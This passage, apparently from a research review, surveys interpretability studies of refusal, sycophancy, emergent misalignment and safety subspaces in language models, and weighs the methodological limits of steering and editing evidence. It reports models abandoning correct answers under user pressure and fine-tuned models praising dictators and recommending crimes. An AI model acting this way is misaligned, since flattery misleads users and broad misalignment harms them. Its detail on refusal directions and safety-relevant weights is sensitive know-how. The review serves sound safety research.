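Log-odds of 4.94 are odds of about 140 to 1 in favour of refusing. Restoring one number per token recovered 94.2% of what the disruption had removed. This was partly to be expected, because the disruption itself came from projecting out the same direction. The other 3,583 dimensions could still have mattered more, since the disrupted connections feed into those too. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu limit the claim to this disruption and this measurement, and do not conclude that refusal is one-dimensional in general.

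### Sycophancy

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) asked whether language models, like people, can agree with someone for different reasons. They gave a Gemma 2 model 948 situations involving social pressure, each under four system prompts. One prompt was neutral, and the other three each described a different persona, one that agrees out of warmth, one that agrees to win approval and one that agrees to avoid conflict. They subtracted the activation under the neutral prompt from the activation under each persona prompt to get the change that persona caused. For each persona, they then used PCA to find the eight directions that best captured this change.

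Adding a persona's average change within its eight directions to a neutral run recovered 98% of the behavioural shift for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance, but projecting the directions out of a sycophantic run had an effect of less than 7%. Jain and colleagues attribute the gap to redundancy, arguing that the personas share a dominant sycophancy direction and that the model keeps enough of the signal elsewhere to behave as before.

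However, the two percentages have different scales. The removal score compares KL divergences:

necessity = (KL after removal − KL after random removal) ÷ (KL after zeroing the layer − KL after random removal)

Setting a whole layer's activation to zero changes far more than the model's sycophancy. Suppose switching from sycophantic to neutral answers gives a KL divergence of 0.5, zeroing the layer gives 8, and removing random directions gives almost 0. If the score runs from 0% for random directions to 100% for zeroing the layer, an edit that eliminated sycophancy completely would score only about 6%. The KL divergence between the sycophantic and neutral runs would be a better maximum for the scale.

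Another of their results also makes it less likely that a single activation holds spare copies of the persona signal. At layer 18, a probe restricted to the part of the activation outside the eight directions identified the personas only 29–41% of the time. But the removal test edited only the last token at one layer, so other tokens could still hold copies of the signal, and later layers could copy it back.

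Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu compared the effect of replacing the component along their sycophancy direction with the effect of replacing the rest of the activation. They ran their Qwen model on pairs of instructions, one asking for sycophantic answers and one for the opposite, and measured how much the model preferred sycophantic answers under each. At layer 20 of the sycophantic run, they replaced parts of the activation with values from the other run. Replacing only the component along the direction removed 30% of the difference in preference. Replacing everything except that component removed 49%, and replacing the whole activation removed 81%.

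The two partial effects add up to 78%, close to the full effect, so the parts don't seem to be redundant. If each could sustain sycophancy alone, both partial replacements would have had little effect and the full one a large effect. The direction seems to carry a real but minor share of the signal. Steering along it still cut the average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7, as rated by another language model. The 30% isn't directly comparable with the 94% for refusal, because the refusal experiment repaired damage that researchers had caused along the direction itself, while this one compared two natural instructions.

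The residual stream may not be the best place to edit sycophancy. An attention block consists of several heads, each of which brings in its own information from other tokens. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, compared edits to a few of these heads with edits elsewhere, in Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. The model answered a factual question, the user replied "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model answered again. A probe on Gemma's residual stream distinguished sycophantic examples from others 99.6% of the time, but steering along probe directions worked best in a small number of heads in the middle layers:

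| Edit | Accuracy of second answer, Gemma | Accuracy of second answer, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| Random direction in the heads | 42.7% | 39.0% |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 46.9% | 39.0% |
| Probe direction in the heads | 53.6% | 49.3% |
| Prompt asking for truthfulness | 48.1% | 48.2% |

When Genadi and colleagues edited the heads, the accuracy of first answers barely changed. Llama abandoned 25.0% of its correct first answers, down from 51.7%, although the prompt did almost as well on second-answer accuracy. In Gemma, the share fell only from 40.7% to 34.4%. Gemma's figures imply that over half of its gain in second-answer accuracy came from correcting wrong first answers.

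In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction that predicts whether a model will give in to this kind of pressure. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, which abandoned correct answers for wrong ones in 42% and 43% of cases. They scored each direction with the metric AxBench uses for detection, where guessing scores 0.5.

In a pilot on Qwen with 52 cases, a difference in means scored 0.81 on the data used to compute it but only 0.53 on held-out questions. With 1,536 dimensions and so few cases, the method can fit almost any labelling of the data it is computed from. In the full experiment, the best scores on held-out questions were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, against chance thresholds of 0.57 and 0.58 from directions computed with shuffled labels. The same procedure detected whether the user had pushed back at all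 with a perfect score of 1.0, so it can find a strong direction when there is one.

These results don't necessarily contradict the 99.6% that Genadi and colleagues reported, because the two tasks differ. Genadi and colleagues' examples include the model's second reply, where an apology can reveal the correct label. Aamir and Bin Adil use smaller models and read the activation before that reply begins, when the model has only the question, its first answer and the user's objection. They planned to test removal only if a direction scored at least 0.70, so their result concerns prediction and doesn't show whether some direction could control the behaviour. Their search would also have missed a direction spread over several dimensions or located in the attention heads.

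Removal has worked better on attention heads that carry the user's opinion. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave three open models multiple-choice science questions that the models answered correctly on their own but incorrectly after a user endorsed a wrong option. They copied activations from the run without the user's opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, information about the user's opinion reached the final token at around layer 12, but the model selected an answer only from layer 17 onwards.

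Chen and colleagues then looked for the heads responsible. To exclude heads that simply look up answers, they also ran a test with no user opinion, in which they swapped the letters of two options so that the correct letter changed. A group of heads before layer 17 affected the answer mainly when the user had given an opinion. Disabling a few of them removed most of the sycophancy in Llama and barely reduced accuracy on questions without an opinion. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the signal was spread over more heads.

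Eight of the ten most important early heads were the same whether the model wrote an answer or chose a letter. But when the user merely asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the original answer. A direction averaged over conversations with and without that question would mix at least two mechanisms, which may be one reason the results of removing a general sycophancy direction vary so much.

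### Broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples could make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, a model praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that the effect appeared in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a broader set of 48. It largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. The code alone was therefore not enough to cause it, and the apparent intent behind the code seemed to matter.

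One explanation is that training on bad advice strengthens a general representation of a reckless or malicious speaker, which then affects every topic. Nadaf looked for such a representation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same answer after a system prompt that described the speaker as either dangerously reckless or careful, so the difference in activations reflected the description. For each of four domains, Nadaf kept the four directions that best captured this difference. The average overlap between domains was 0.51, compared with about 0.0008 for random subspaces.

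Nadaf then tested the shared subspace in three ways, scoring an answer as misaligned only if it was also coherent:

| Edit | Result | Result with a random control |
|---|---|---|
| Projecting it out throughout fine-tuning | Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Projecting it out after fine-tuning | Misalignment fell by 36% | Rose by 1.6% |
| Adding it to the original model | Misaligned answers rose from 0% to 45.4% | No misalignment |

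Adding activation along the subspace was enough to produce misalignment, and larger additions produced more. The subspace was also necessary for misalignment to develop during training, but removing it afterwards left most of the misalignment in place. The fine-tuned model may have learned other ways to produce the same behaviour, or the later edit may have been weaker. Nadaf's data are consistent with either explanation.

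Removing four random directions is also a weak control, because in a 5,120-dimensional space they contain on average less than 0.1% of an activation's squared length.

The edit that prevented the misalignment also lowered a score for how well the model had learned the narrow behaviour from 0.902 to 0.000, although Nadaf had required that score to stay within 5 points. The narrow behaviour was giving bad advice, and Nadaf scored it on the same alignment scale as the broad behaviour, so any edit that made every answer more aligned would have lowered the score. The edit may have blocked the spread of misalignment, or prevented the model from learning to give bad advice at all. A harmless fine-tune kept its full score under the same projection, so the edit did not stop the model from learning in general, but Nadaf does not count this as independent evidence because it relies on the same scale.

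In a separate experiment, Nadaf tested selectivity more directly by editing the fine-tuned model's weights to try to remove its tendency to behave badly but keep its ability to portray a bad character on request. The selectivity score was the standardised drop in the tendency minus the drop in the ability, so a selective edit would have a clearly positive score. The score was −0.23, with an interval that included zero, so if anything the edit reduced the ability more than the tendency. The test had limited statistical power, so it doesn't prove that the two are inseparable.

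Some ways of suppressing a direction during training can increase misalignment instead of reducing it. Nadaf cites work by Drake and Eberstadt (2026), who steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction throughout fine-tuning instead of projecting the direction out. Misaligned answers rose from 24% to 51%, while steering along a random direction lowered them, though they ran each condition only once. They attribute the increase to training compensating for the steering. Constant subtraction makes the component along the direction negative, and training pushes it back up. Projecting the direction out sets the component to zero on every pass, so training has no negative value to correct.

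Different harmful fine-tunes appear to change models in similar ways. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues found similar misalignment directions in separately fine-tuned models, and could suppress misalignment in one model with a direction from another. Nadaf compared three models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. After subtracting what all fine-tuning had in common, the average changes in their activations had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes to the weights.

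Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether the same attention heads were responsible. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same three subjects and ranked 368 heads by how much each moved the activations towards a misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Giving each model's top five heads the outputs they had before fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers:

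| Fine-tuned on | No edit | Top five heads restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The replies remained at least as coherent as before, so the edit did not work by making the models produce nonsense. But the test used only nine prompts, and some misalignment remained in every model. Some of the agreement between the rankings may also come from the method, because Haseeb and Tahir computed all three directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, written by the medical model. Any peculiarities of those answers would have influenced all three directions.

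Nadaf's work also raises a question about how far the original account of emergent misalignment applies to this model. In Nadaf's own fine-tunes on code, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for models trained on the same code framed as educational. The apparent intent behind the code shifted the first step of training in the expected direction, but did not shift the finished models' answers that way.

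### Does safety training occupy a subspace of its own?

Refusal and much of a model's other good behaviour come from training on human preferences, and researchers dispute where the effects of that training lie. Chaudhury (2025) argues in *Alignment Is Localized* that they occupy a few directions in the middle layers. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* that no subspace is specific to safety. Both claims can be true, because the directions that carry the effects of preference training could also affect behaviour unrelated to safety.

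Chaudhury replaced the activations of the base version of Llama 3.2 1B, one layer at a time, with those of the version trained to follow instructions, and measured how much the model's preference changed between 80 pairs of replies where people had preferred one reply to the other. The effect was largest in the middle layers. At layer 9, the four main components of the trained model's activations produced an average effect of 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations.

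This shows that a low-rank change can be enough to transfer the preference, at least in one small model. It doesn't show what else those four components carry. The reply pairs covered helpfulness as well as harmlessness, and the trained model also differs from the base model in its general ability to follow instructions. The regression result for layer 8 is weaker evidence than it looks. Layer 8 was the only layer where the distance between the two models' activations predicted the effect, but the coefficient was negative, so larger distances went with smaller gains.

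Ponkshe and colleagues tested specificity, mostly in the weights. In five Llama and Qwen models, they took the main directions of the weight change caused by safety or preference training, and found that later harmful training used those directions no more than useful training did. Keeping only the part of an update that lay along them made the model more useful after useful training, and more harmful after harmful training, than keeping an equally large random part did.

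They also fine-tuned models on maths problems mixed with harmful examples, which made up 20% of the data. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, this raised maths accuracy from 47% to about 60% and a harmfulness score from 1.55 to 2.16 on a scale from 1 to 5. Removing the part of the update along the supposed safety directions lowered both. Compared with removing random directions, it reduced maths accuracy faster but harmfulness at about the same rate.

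In their one test of activations, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the subspaces in which activations vary most. The subspaces for two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the subspace for maths problems. A test like this can miss a refusal direction. Suppose activations typically vary by 10 units along each of two axes, while a third axis is +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. The third axis accounts for only 1/(100 + 100 + 1), or 0.5%, of the average squared length. The two main axes are the same for both kinds of request, so their subspaces overlap completely, even though the sign of the third coordinate separates the requests perfectly. The paper's results are therefore compatible with a single direction that controls refusal. They count against the idea that developers could protect safety during further training by keeping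 updates out of a subspace of the weights.

Both sides could be right if preference training acts through a small subspace that also serves many other purposes. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, found something similar in the weights. They copied selected weights from two safety-trained models into matching models without that training, then tested the edited models on requests that only the safety-trained model in each pair had refused. Copying the feed-forward weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention weights. When they added feed-forward weights four layers at a time, layers 8–11 were the best first choice in all six searches.

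Refusal was concentrated in particular weights, but those weights were not always selective. In the pair based on a DeepSeek model, copying all the feed-forward weights restored 19 of 30 refusals on one set of harmful prompts, but also made the model refuse 11 of 30 harmless prompts. Copying the attention weights restored only 5 refusals and caused none on harmless prompts. In the Llama pair, copying the feed-forward weights restored 21 of 30 refusals and caused none on harmless prompts, but only five harmless prompts were available to test.

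## Does a successful edit show where a behaviour is represented?

When an edit to a few directions or layers restores refusals or produces misalignment, it shows only how the model responds to the new activation, not where the model represents the behaviour. This is true even if the edit is selective, changing the target behaviour and little else. The model may respond strongly to a value that plays no part in its normal behaviour, and edits at many unrelated places may have the same effect.

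### A direction the model never used

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a way for a swap to succeed through a part of the activation that normally does nothing. It needs only two dimensions. Suppose the input sets the first coordinate of an activation to −1 or 1, while the second coordinate is always 0. The output equals the second coordinate and ignores the first. Take h = (−1, 0) as the base, s = (1, 0) as the source and v = (1, 1)/√2 as the direction. Then v·h = −0.71 and v·s = 0.71, so the swap adds 1.41v, which is (1, 1):

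h′ = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The output changes from 0 to 1 through a coordinate that the model had never used. Swapping either coordinate alone, or the whole activation, has no effect:

| Swap | Resulting activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Along v | (0, 1) | 1 |

The first coordinate differs between the two inputs but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but never varies. Because the direction v combines them, swapping the component along v between the inputs uses the difference in the first coordinate to change the second. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the swap makes it look as if the model stores the feature along v.

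Distributed alignment search (DAS) can easily find such a direction, because it selects directions only by the outputs after a swap. If v makes an angle α with the first axis, the swap changes the second coordinate by 2 sin α cos α, which is largest at 45°. Gradient descent would therefore move towards an equal mixture of the two coordinates.

In GPT-2 Small, each feed-forward block computes a hidden activation of 3,072 numbers and multiplies it by a matrix to get the 768 numbers that it adds to the residual stream. The hidden activation can therefore change along at least 2,304 independent directions without affecting anything that follows.

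Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John then gives something to somebody, so the next word should be "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to predict the other name. The feed-forward block in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find one direction in that block's hidden activation and another in the residual stream just after it. They then replaced the activation's component along each direction with the component from a sentence that differed only in the order of the names, which should make the model prefer "John". The test sentences used new names, objects, places and wording.

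| Swap at layer 8 | Preference for the right name removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block: whole hidden activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Feed-forward block: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without the part that has no effect | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without the part that the name-choosing heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

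The middle column shows how much the difference between the two names' logits fell. A figure above 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. The feed-forward results follow the pattern of the toy example. Swapping along the learned direction had a sizeable effect, but removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output eliminated most of it. Swapping the whole hidden activation slightly strengthened the right answer. All three swaps worked in the residual stream.

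They also ran the search on a feed-forward block with random weights, adding the change in its output to the real block's output. DAS found a direction there with an even larger effect than the one in the real block. A random block can't have learned to represent the order of the names, but it can still pass on differences in its input, and its output can still influence later layers. The illusion requires only these two conditions, so Makelov and colleagues expect to find such directions in most feed-forward blocks between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it.

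### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations. They use a toy network from the original paper that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden neurons hold (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. Makelov and colleagues regard the third neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), as the one that really carries the signal and (1, 1, 0)/√2 as an illusion. When the network is given an input of 1, replacing the activation's component along either direction with its value for an input of 5 changes the output from 1 to 5.

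Wu and colleagues then remove the part of (0, 0, 1) that has no effect on the output, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this shorter vector gives only 1.8, so the supposedly real direction fails the test. But the result depends on leaving the vector short. The original test swaps along a unit vector, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1 restores the output to 5. (A footnote in the reply states that rescaling would make the shortfall worse, which is incorrect.)

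| Direction | Full swap | No-effect part removed | Same, rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1), "real" | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2, "illusory" | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

The calculation is flawed, but the objection still holds for this network because neither version of the test separates the two directions correctly. The network outputs a single number, so only one direction can affect the output. Removing the part of any other direction that has no effect leaves that same direction. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where a feed-forward block has 768 outputs.

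Wu and colleagues also argue that DAS never found anything in the feed-forward block. They consider an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 4% a failure, given that the model gets 91.6% of the original sentences right and edits to the residual stream reach about 70%. They distrust the other measure, the share of the model's preference that an edit removes, because it can be large when nothing important has changed. For example, lowering the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% would remove about half of the preference. But the preference in GPT-2 was much larger. The unedited model favoured the right name by about 27 to 1, and removing 46.7% of an average preference of that size leaves about 6 to 1. The edit had a real effect, but it was rarely large enough to change the answer.

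Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues used DAS to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, training a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that a direction trained on one pair only has to produce that pair's answer, so it probably wouldn't work for other facts. In the conference version of their paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) accept that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger, who led the development of DAS, co-wrote both that version and the reply by Wu and colleagues.

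The remaining dispute is partly about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues regard these directions as facts about how networks work. A network that computes x − x + x copies its input in two ways, and neither is more real than the other. Makelov and colleagues concede that the layer 8 block could contain two name-order signals that normally cancel out. They think this is unlikely because the same would have to be true of every feed-forward block where such a direction exists, including one with random weights.

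Both groups still conclude that GPT-2's feed-forward block carries little or no information about the order of the names. Wu and colleagues found that IIA was about 11% in the residual stream entering layer 8, 48% in the output of the attention block alone, and 69% in the residual stream leaving the layer. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything the model adds at a token must pass through it. Most of the steering experiments on refusal and sycophancy already edit the residual stream, so they are less vulnerable to this illusion than edits inside a feed-forward block.

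### Edits can work at random places

Even if the model uses the edited part, editing other parts might work just as well. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tests this on a well-known method for making models more truthful. The method trains a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca, selects the 16 heads whose probes best distinguish true answers from false ones, and steers those heads along a difference in means.

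The selected heads seemed special at first, because steering them gave much better results than steering 16 random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ over 16 random sets). The score multiplied truthfulness by informativeness, so a model couldn't do well by refusing to answer. But the comparison favours the selected heads, because a head where true and false answers are hard to tell apart will give a noisy difference in means. Steering such a head may fail because the vector is poor rather than because the location is wrong.

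Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best edit at each location. They trained edits of the form

r′ = r + (a·o) Σ W_h b_h

where r is the residual stream after the attention block has added its usual output, r′ is the edited version, o contains the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, and W_h is the matrix that carries head h's output into the residual stream. The vector b_h is what the edit adds to head h, and a·o sets the strength for each token. To confine the edit to certain heads, they set b_h to zero for all the others.

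They trained a and b on pairs of answers to the same question, one truthful (y⁺) and one not (y⁻), by minimising

Σ [log(P(y⁺)/P₀(y⁺)) − log(P(y⁻)/P₀(y⁻)) − 1/(2τ)]²

P₀ is a probability from the unedited model, and P is the same probability after the edit. The loss is lowest when the edit raises the truthful answer's probability relative to the untruthful one's by a fixed amount set by τ. This is an existing method for training models on human preferences, applied to far fewer numbers.

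At the 16 selected heads, the trained edits worked about as well as using the same objective to adjust the attention blocks throughout the model. But trained edits at the 16 random heads were often just as good, which weakens the usual inference from a successful edit to the conclusion that the edited heads represent truthfulness. Wang and Veitch also tried 24 single heads chosen at random, and five of them matched the model-wide adjustment. None of the five had a high probe accuracy. If five in 24 heads worked throughout the model, the total would be about 200, although a sample this small is compatible with about 90 to 400.

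The edits are less local than they look. Because a is unrestricted, an edit that writes to a single head can set its strength using information from all 32 heads in the layer. Keeping the strength constant would better test what one head can do, and the edit might then succeed at fewer heads. The selected heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may have some connection with how the model rates answers it is given. But a trained edit that works at the selected heads isn't evidence that they are special if the same procedure also works at heads chosen at random.

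### Locating a fact did not predict where to edit it

Research on factual knowledge had already separated whether an edit succeeds from where the information is represented. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied edits to weights rather than activations, and located facts with causal tracing. In one example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3% as the city of the Space Needle. Adding random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" cuts this to 0.1%. The researcher then restores the original activations in a few layers at a time. The more of the lost probability this recovers, the more information those layers supposedly carry about the fact.

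ROME, a popular editing method, rewrites a weight matrix in one feed-forward block so that the model gives a new answer. The block is chosen because causal tracing gives high scores there on average. If tracing shows where to edit, ROME should work best on facts that tracing locates in the edited layer. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing scores and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

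Those two percentages partly reflect a ceiling, because ROME achieved over 96% of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. But the conclusion also held for other editing methods and goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where the layer explained less of the variation. Across all of these, tracing explained at most 3.2% of the variation beyond what the layer explained. Tracing explained the most when the edit had to restore the right answer to a prompt with noise in it, which is almost the same task as tracing.

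Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to, so an edit at one layer can override what the model has gathered at others. Makelov and colleagues offer a more specific mechanism. They showed that a ROME edit in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL is nearly equivalent to an activation edit along a single direction. When they removed the part of that direction that has no effect on the block's output, the edit's success, which had been close to 1 in many cases, fell below 0.001. ROME can therefore work by activating a previously inactive pathway, whether or not the layer stores the fact.

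### A search flexible enough to fit any algorithm

A search can also succeed by doing part of the computation itself. In principle, we could replace the rotation in DAS with any invertible map. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an argument by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently powerful non-linear map can align any causal model with a network. Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A restricted map may miss variables that the network stores in a non-linear form, but if the map is unrestricted, a perfect IIA is weak evidence of which algorithm the network uses.

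A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation holds two inputs p and q, each −1 or 1, and a later layer works out whether they are equal. We want to test the false hypothesis that the network has already computed the answer at this layer. Consider the map

(p, q) → (pq, q)

The first new coordinate is 1 if the inputs are equal and −1 if they aren't. With (1, 1) as the base and (1, −1) as the source, the mapped activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (−1, 1), and the inverse map turns this into the activation (−1, 1). The two inputs now differ, so the network outputs "not equal", as the hypothesis predicts. The edit works for all 16 combinations of base and source, so the IIA is 100% even though the map, rather than the network at this layer, compares p and q.

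A rotation can't do this, because each rotated coordinate is a weighted sum of p and q, and no weighted sum equals their product on all four inputs. For example, swapping p alone gives the right answer in only 8 of the 16 cases. Restricting DAS to rotations therefore prevents the search from computing non-linear functions that the network has not yet computed.

The restriction assumes that the network stores each variable in a flat subspace, that this subspace is the same for every input, and that different variables have perpendicular subspaces. Grant had earlier extended DAS to general linear maps, which drop only the last assumption. If any of these assumptions is false, DAS can miss a variable that the network uses. A high IIA also doesn't prove that they are true, since the illusory direction in GPT-2's feed-forward block came from a search restricted to a single direction.

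### Activations that the model would not produce

In the two-dimensional illusion, the swap created the activation (0, 1), which no input produces. Grant and colleagues show that this problem is common. Suppose a model's activations fill a circle of radius 1. Swapping the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. They prove that swapping coordinates can produce activations outside the normal range for almost any shape of distribution, except a box aligned with the coordinates. In practice, they found that using a difference in means, a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions or Boundless DAS shifted activations away from their normal distribution.

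An unusual activation doesn't undermine a claim about a model's behaviour if later layers treat it exactly like a normal one. For example, if the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the edit adds a vector u for which Wu = 0, then W(h + u) = Wh and nothing afterwards can change. The unusual activation could still undermine a claim about the steps between the edit and the behaviour.

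Their example of a harmful case uses a difference in means. A small network has four inputs and three hidden units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if the units sum to more than zero, and "B" otherwise. There are two activations of each class, and the difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the B activations gives the last two rows:

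| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 0), edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 1), edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The edit succeeds in both cases, but in the first it works only through unit 3, which is never active on normal inputs. Someone who saw only the answers would conclude that the edit had reproduced what makes an input an A.

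An unused pathway can also cause side effects that a test misses. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, whose score depends on unit 3 and on a number from the context. For the first B activation, C normally wins only if that number exceeds 1.25. The edit activates unit 3, so C wins whenever the number exceeds 0.75. The edit would look perfectly selective in a test that used only low context values, but at a value of 1 the edited model would wrongly answer C.

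Their remedy adds a penalty to the training of DAS. For each swap, they collect normal activations that already have the variable values that the swap should produce, and average them to get a target c. Training then minimises

DAS loss + ε[½|h′ − c|² − ½cos(h′, c)]

which pulls the edited activation h′ towards the target. In the price-comparison task with Alpaca, small values of ε brought the edited activations closer to normal ones without lowering IIA. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on the penalty alone (applied only within the causal subspaces) cut the distance between the two distributions from 0.032 to 0.007. It also made the learned alignment work better on classes outside the training data.

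The remedy reduces the risk but can't rule out hidden pathways, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge. Its target is an average of normal activations, which may not itself be normal. In the example above, the average of the two A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). This sets all three units to zero, so the network would output "B". The penalty also doesn't distinguish harmless departures from harmful ones, because nobody has a general method for telling them apart.

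### Does later computation use the new value?

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* proposes a more demanding test. If an edit has really changed something the model tracks, later steps should use the new value as they would use a normal one.

In one experiment, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. At the token where the model had written this bit, they edited the activation within a 16-dimensional subspace so that it represented the opposite value, and left the written text unchanged. In the two versions of the task, the state the model wrote after the next move matched what the rules give for the edited bit 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for edits in random subspaces.

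Two further tests checked whether the edit had simply pushed the model towards a particular answer. The first kept the edited state but changed the next move. The model's answer changed accordingly, matching the actual move more often than the alternative by 57 and 68 percentage points. The second copied in an activation from a run where the state had the desired value but the next move led to a different result. In the first version of the task, the model applied the current move 80% of the time and reproduced the other run's result 20% of the time. A Mistral model gave similar or stronger results on all these tests.

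Ordinary steering had a different internal effect. The researchers built a task vector by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts with correct examples. On the first version of the state task, this vector produced the desired next state 64% of the time, compared with 80% for the direct edit. But at most 13.4% of the vector's squared length lay in the subspace that held the state, a difference that would have been hard to detect from the model's outputs alone.

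They then examined two language tasks where steering worked well, converting verbs to the past tense in Qwen and translating English into Spanish in Llama. Each prompt came in a version with correct examples and a version with the answers shuffled. If the task vector recreates the state that correct examples produce, copying that state into the shuffled run should also work, and so should a vector of the same size as the natural difference between the runs. As a reference, they copied the final token's activation from the correct run at the chosen layer and every later one:

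| Edit to the shuffled run | Qwen, share of reference effect | Llama, share of reference effect |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the activation at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the task vector, natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add the task vector, usual size | 54% | 82% |

At its usual size, the vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. It changed the answer without recreating the activation the model reaches when it has correct examples. The researchers also tested changing which labels stood for which answers. The unedited models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse with them, so the vector was not a general signal for "the correct answer".

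These results cover one task and one layer in each model, chosen because steering worked well there. Copying one token at one layer may also fail because the relevant information is at other tokens, so a failure wouldn't show that there is no natural state to recreate.

### What would strengthen the inference

To show that a behaviour is represented in a particular location, researchers need to compare that location with others. They could search equally hard for the best edit at each of the other locations and report how many of those edits work as well. They could also repeat the search with random weights in the component they are studying. If they still find an edit that works, its success can't depend on what that component learned.

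Evidence about what writes to a direction and what reads from it is harder to produce by accident than a successful edit. Makelov and colleagues collected both kinds for a residual-stream direction they found in GPT-2 using DAS. The attention heads that earlier research had identified as the source of the name signal did write to it. To test what reads from it, they calculated which change to the residual stream would most shift the attention of the name-choosing heads from one name to the other. The direction of that change had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the DAS direction, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Researchers can run such a check only when they already know a lot about the mechanism, which is rarely true of sycophancy.

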